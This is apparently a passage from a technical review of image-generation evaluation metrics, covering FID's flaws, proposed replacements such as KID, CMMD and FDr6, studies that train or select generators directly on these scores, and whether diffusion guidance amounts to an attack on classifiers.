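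FID's disagreements with human judgment are more worrying, because the metric is meant to approximate that judgment. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues collected 207,000 judgments from over 1,000 paid participants, who saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real. The images came from 41 generators and their training sets. No existing metric correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had better FIDs. The participants judged only realism, but a lack of variety in the diffusion models' images did not explain this disagreement. According to *M3-Score* (2026), Jayasumana and colleagues showed in 2024 that FID can also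 contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images are distorted.

FID's reliability also depends on the choice of real images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images, according to ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. FID also improved when measured against two face datasets, but it got worse against ImageNet and two other varied datasets. On the varied datasets, FID mostly followed how much of the real images' variety the generator covered, which can shrink as individual images get better. The study used one generator and a proxy for quality, so it does not establish how general the effect is.

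### What the replacements fix and inherit

Most proposed replacements change the features or how they are compared. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same Inception features up to their third moments, rather than only their mean and covariance, and has no sample-size bias. CMMD, proposed by Jayasumana and colleagues, uses CLIP features and a comparison that can detect any difference between two distributions. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping the Fréchet formula but taking the features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. Chen's ZID combines six statistics and shows whether the generated images vary too little or too much.

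| Metric | What it fixes | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated FID (Chong and Forsyth) | Most of the sample-size bias | Inception features, mean and covariance only |
| KID | Sample-size bias | Inception features, blindness beyond third moments |
| R-FID | Sensitivity to small pixel changes | Training on ImageNet classes, mean and covariance only |
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features | Dependence on ImageNet classes | Mean and covariance only, sample-size bias |
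| CMMD | Dependence on ImageNet classes, sample-size bias, mean and covariance only | A network without adversarial training |
| ZID | Mean and covariance only | Weaknesses of whichever features it uses |

Changing only how the features are compared does not fix the class problem. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose faces to lower FID, KID fell by 87.5%, and a version of KID that compares all moments fell by 88.1%, although they had optimized neither. KID also fails on the generator that outputs only −1 and 1, because it compares only the first three moments, and the generator matches the normal distribution in all three. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for the generator and 3 for the normal distribution.

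Replacing Inception's features with another network's doesn't fix the formula, which still compares only means and covariances. Chen tested this with DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, by drawing random features from a Gaussian fitted to the features of real CIFAR-10 images. The random features had a distance of 33.9 from the real ones, compared with 76.5 for held-out real images.

CMMD avoids both problems, but its features still come from CLIP, a network whose gradients an attacker can follow. Copying a photograph's features onto noise requires only those gradients, so it would probably work on CLIP unless someone trained CLIP to resist it. CLIP also learned from 400 million pictures, according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), and *M3-Score* points out that because these were mostly everyday pictures, CLIP is a questionable choice for evaluating medical scans. The dependence on the reference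 dataset may be even harder to remove, since Lee and Pak also found it with KID and with DINOv2 features.

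## Training and choosing generators by their scores

The attacks described so far altered images or picked among finished ones, without changing the generator's weights. Researchers can also train a generator to improve its score on a metric, or build several generators and keep the one with the best score. Both methods give the optimizer less freedom than editing pixels does. A generator must use the same weights to turn every random input into an image, and a researcher can only select from the generators available. In experiments, the images sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

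### Adding FID to a GAN's loss

FID is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change to a generator's weights would affect the score. Doing this at every training step used to be very slow. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) sped it up in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* by estimating FID from only 128 generated images at a time. The features of so few images vary in at most 127 directions, so they could replace a calculation on a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix with one on a 128-by-128 matrix. This cut the time per step from about 12 seconds to 0.23.

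They added this estimate to the ordinary losses of three GANs. On CIFAR-10, the FID of one, SNGAN, fell from 21.81 to 11.48. Another improved from 15.67 to 11.03 on celebrity faces, and the third from 129.48 to 97.64 on ImageNet. The reported distances use a different set of real images from the one used in training, so the gains did not come from matching quirks of the training set.

Training on FID can lower FID without improving the images, so Mathiasen and Hvilshøj also inspected the images themselves. When they removed SNGAN's discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued with FID alone, the generator began to produce unrealistic artifacts. Glow, which has no discriminator, also produced unrealistic artifacts when they trained it on likelihood and FID together. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suspect that a discriminator learns to recognize such artifacts and penalizes them.

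But training on FID alone did not always make images worse. They took a trained BigGAN, discarded its discriminator and trained it further on FID. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a headless dog gained ears, eyes or a head. Some versions of the dog gained two heads, possibly because FID's first term compares average features. If one feature measures the number of heads and the generated images have too few, adding a second head to the same dog improves that term as much as adding a head to another dog. The evidence of improvement is thin, since they discuss only two of the 64 images they tracked and allowed only the generator's first two layers to change.

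### Training on FID at scale

An FID computed from one batch is too noisy to train the best generators, and computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take too much memory and time. Yang and colleagues solved this by estimating the distance from many past images while taking gradients from the current batch only:

1. Generate 50,000 images with the starting generator and store averages from which the mean and covariance of their features follow.
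2. Generate a new batch of 1,024 images and compute their features.
3. Blend the batch into the stored averages, giving it a small weight, and compute the Fréchet distance to the real images.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance, treating the stored averages as constants, and update the generator's weights.
5. Save the blended averages and return to step 2.

Another version keeps a queue of recent features instead of running averages. The smallest model of pMF, a family of generators that make an image in a single step, had an FID of 3.31 before this training. Using the current batch alone worsened it to 3.84, while a queue of 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89 and the running averages lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 lowered it only to 1.22, because many of its features came from outdated versions of the generator.

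The largest pMF model reached an FID of 0.72 against the ImageNet training images, compared with 1.68 for the real validation images. The generated images therefore match the mean and covariance of the training set more closely than the validation images do, but this does not mean they look more real.

To check for this, Yang and colleagues introduced FDr6, which uses six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. For each network they compute

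FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

where FD is the Fréchet distance in that network's feature space. FDr6 is the average of the six ratios. Real validation images score exactly 1, and higher is worse. The metric still compares only means and covariances, but a generator can no longer do well by satisfying one network.

For the smallest pMF model, training on Inception features alone improved FDr6 from 13.70 to 10.81. Training on SigLIP2 features alone worsened FID to 7.71 but improved FDr6 to 5.85. Training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together gave an FID of 0.94 and an FDr6 of 4.20. The combination also cut the ratio for CLIP, which was not used in training, from 23.30 to 9.81, whereas Inception alone cut it to 21.07.

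Yang and colleagues then asked 17 people to compare pairs of image grids, each grid containing nine images from the same class as the other. They chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, casting 2,929 valid votes in total. In all three families of generators, people preferred images from the trained models to those from the base models, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images.

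The trained models in this study all learned from the three-network combination, so the votes do not show whether people would like the results of training on Inception alone. Yang and colleagues judged the Inception-only model to look better than its base model, but they found that models trained on newer networks had better object structure despite much worse FIDs.

### When the generator exploits the metric

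As a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained the smallest pMF model on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times larger than usual. The Inception Score rose from 254.6 to 660 and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had visible artifacts and unnatural colors, and FDr6 worsened from 13.70 to 50.66. Several similar runs in the same paper reached Inception Scores between 500 and 900 and FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1. These runs show that a generator can learn by itself to make bad images that score well, which Barratt and Sharma's attack had not established.

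The failure can also appear without such extreme settings. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained JiT, a diffusion model converted to work in one step, on Inception features alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, while the ratio for CLIP, a held-out feature space, worsened by 8.5%. They call this Fréchet hacking. The figures cover only one held-out network and one stretch of training, but the researchers also saw artifacts in the images.

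Their remedy is to add another copy of the Inception network and train it alongside the generator. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the generator's weights to reduce the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, in the feature spaces of both the fixed networks and the copy. The second holds the generator fixed and changes the copy's weights to increase the distance in the copy's feature space. If the generator leaves a flaw that the fixed networks barely register, the copy can become more sensitive to it.

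The copy could also increase the distance by making all its features larger. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the distance by 100 without revealing any new flaw. Gao and colleagues therefore rescale the features so that those of real images always have a mean of zero and roughly the same variance in every direction. Without this step, training became unstable and FDr6 rose to 58.50.

They compared the remedy with Yang and colleagues' three-network training on the smallest JiT model. The remedy lowered the average ratio for the three held-out networks from 8.45 to 6.03. When the extra copy was frozen, the ratio was 8.71, so the gain depended on the copy continuing to learn. An ordinary discriminator that judges small patches of the image did not help, giving a ratio of 8.90. On the largest pMF model, the remedy improved the held-out average only from 2.69 to 2.50.

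One of their controls fits the hacking explanation poorly. When they simply trained longer with the fixed networks, the held-out average barely changed, from 8.45 to 8.63. Their figures imply that the average for the three networks used in training worsened from 2.6 to 6.8. A generator exploiting those networks should have scored better on them, so the longer run looks more like unstable training than hacking.

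### Search space and strength of optimization

Whether training on a metric helps depends on which images the optimizer can reach and how far it optimizes. In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) severely restricted the reachable images. They froze a generator that fills in an image patch by patch, normally in random order, and trained a second network to choose the order. They based its reward on how much each finished image would lower FID.

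The table compares this with two of Yang and colleagues' runs. The last column averages the ratios for the five networks other than Inception. None of these runs used those five networks.

| What the optimizer could change | FID | Average ratio, other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the patches only | 4.09 → 2.78 | 13.7 → 13.3 |
| All weights, small steps | 3.31 → 0.81 | 16.0 → 12.9 |
| All weights, steps 100 times larger | 3.31 → 2.09 | 16.0 → 60.5 |

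Changing the order cannot produce arbitrary noise, because the frozen generator still produces every patch. But not all of the gain is real, since FID fell by 32% and the held-out average by only 3%. The same thing happened when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected from face images that had already been generated.

Optimizing a score can damage images even when little can be adjusted. Gao and colleagues froze a pMF generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to every image it made. The pattern left visible artifacts but improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Unlike a patch order, a noise pattern does not have to resemble anything in a photograph.

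The last two rows show the effect of optimization strength. Small steps keep the generator near its starting point, where its images already resemble photographs and better features often mean better images. Large steps can take it well beyond that region, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The two rows differ in more than strength, however, because the stress test targeted the Inception Score as well as FID.

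### Choosing models by score

Barratt and Sharma made a broader claim in 2018, which they did not test. They argued that using the Inception Score to decide when to stop training, tune settings or choose an architecture also tends to push generators toward adversarial examples. They expected competition for high scores to have the same effect on the whole field, but to matter only over a long time.

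Choosing the model with the highest Inception Score optimizes the score much less strongly than gradient descent does. If the scores of 1,000 candidate models follow a bell curve, the best is on average only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The candidates were trained on other objectives, so none of them is likely to output noise.

Architecture search is a good test because it automates the selection. *AutoGAN* (Gong, Chang and colleagues, 2019) trained a controller network to assemble generators from standard parts, such as different types of convolution and upsampling. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary GAN loss, and the controller's reward was their Inception Score. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective GAN Architecture Search* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) searched the same set of designs with a more efficient method and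 two different rewards.

| Generator | Chosen for | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | Designed by hand | 8.22 | 21.7 |
| AutoGAN | IS | 8.55 | 12.42 |
| Tian and colleagues | IS | 8.81 | 15.64 |
| Tian and colleagues | IS and FID | 8.51 | 11.26 |

AutoGAN's FID was the best reported at the time, although the search never used FID. The design also had the best FID when Gong and colleagues retrained it on a different dataset, STL-10. Barratt and Sharma predicted the opposite. The more efficient search then found a design with a higher Inception Score but a worse FID than AutoGAN's, though its FID was still much better than SNGAN's. Because there was only one top design per reward, chance could explain part of the difference. A design that exploited the Inception network might also do well on both metrics.

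Lee and Pak cite a 2025 result in which choosing a generation setting to minimize FID could produce the worst individual images according to ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. Selecting by FID failed in that case, but the chosen setting was not an adversarial example.

### Is guidance an attack?

Guidance is a harder case because it can use a classifier's gradients while making an image. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, each step of a diffusion model also moves the image along the gradient of ln p(y=j|x), where j is the desired class. Barratt and Sharma's attack followed the sign of the same gradient. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans asked whether classifier guidance improves the Inception Score and FID simply because it attacks classifiers.

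They answered by removing the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to estimate the noise in an image both with and without the class label, then combined the two estimates at every step:

(1 + w) · ε(x, j) − w · ε(x)

Here ε(x, j) is the estimate with the label, ε(x) is the estimate without it, and w is the strength of the guidance. The formula amplifies the difference the label makes. Varying w produced a trade-off between the Inception Score and FID similar to that of classifier guidance, so the gains do not require a classifier's gradients. Classifier-guided images could still contain some adversarial changes, but the risk is smaller than in Barratt and Sharma's attack because the guiding classifier is a separate network trained on noisy images.

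Guidance favors exaggerated examples even without a classifier. If the estimates were perfect, both methods would produce an image x with a probability proportional to p(x|j) · p(j|x)^w, which favors images that are easy to classify. In Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, the most likely output for the right-hand class moves from 1 without guidance to 1.40 when w is 1 and 1.97 when w is 4. Ho and Salimans show the same effect with three classes in two dimensions, where guidance pushes each class away from the others and squeezes it into a smaller region. The images can then be classified with greater certainty, which raises the Inception Score.

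### Generators that outscore real images

This helps explain why every generator in Yang and colleagues' main comparison has a higher Inception Score than real photographs, which score 232.2. Most of these generators use guidance. Real photographs often contain several objects or show one from an odd angle, so a generator's cleaner, more typical pictures are easier to classify.

Guidance during generation cannot fully explain high Inception Scores, because after training on Fréchet distances, two JiT models scored 313 and 317 without guidance. A high score also does not imply an attack on the Inception network. Training the smallest pMF model on SigLIP2 features alone, without using Inception, raised its score from 254.6 to 399.4 and also improved FDr6.

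The same comparison is a rough test of Barratt and Sharma's claim about competition, eight years after they made it. If the field had drifted toward adversarial examples, the generators with the best FIDs should do badly in other feature spaces. Among those not trained on Fréchet distances, the three with the lowest FIDs (BAR-L, RAE-XL and REPA-E, between 1.01 and 1.17) also have the three lowest values of FDr6, between 3.04 and 3.57. RAE-XL and REPA-E learned partly from other pretrained networks, which may give them an advantage on this metric. The two metrics sometimes rank generators differently. Drift-L, a one-step generator, has a better FID than the older SiT-XL/2 (1.43 against 2.12) but a worse FDr6 (10.51 against 8.44).
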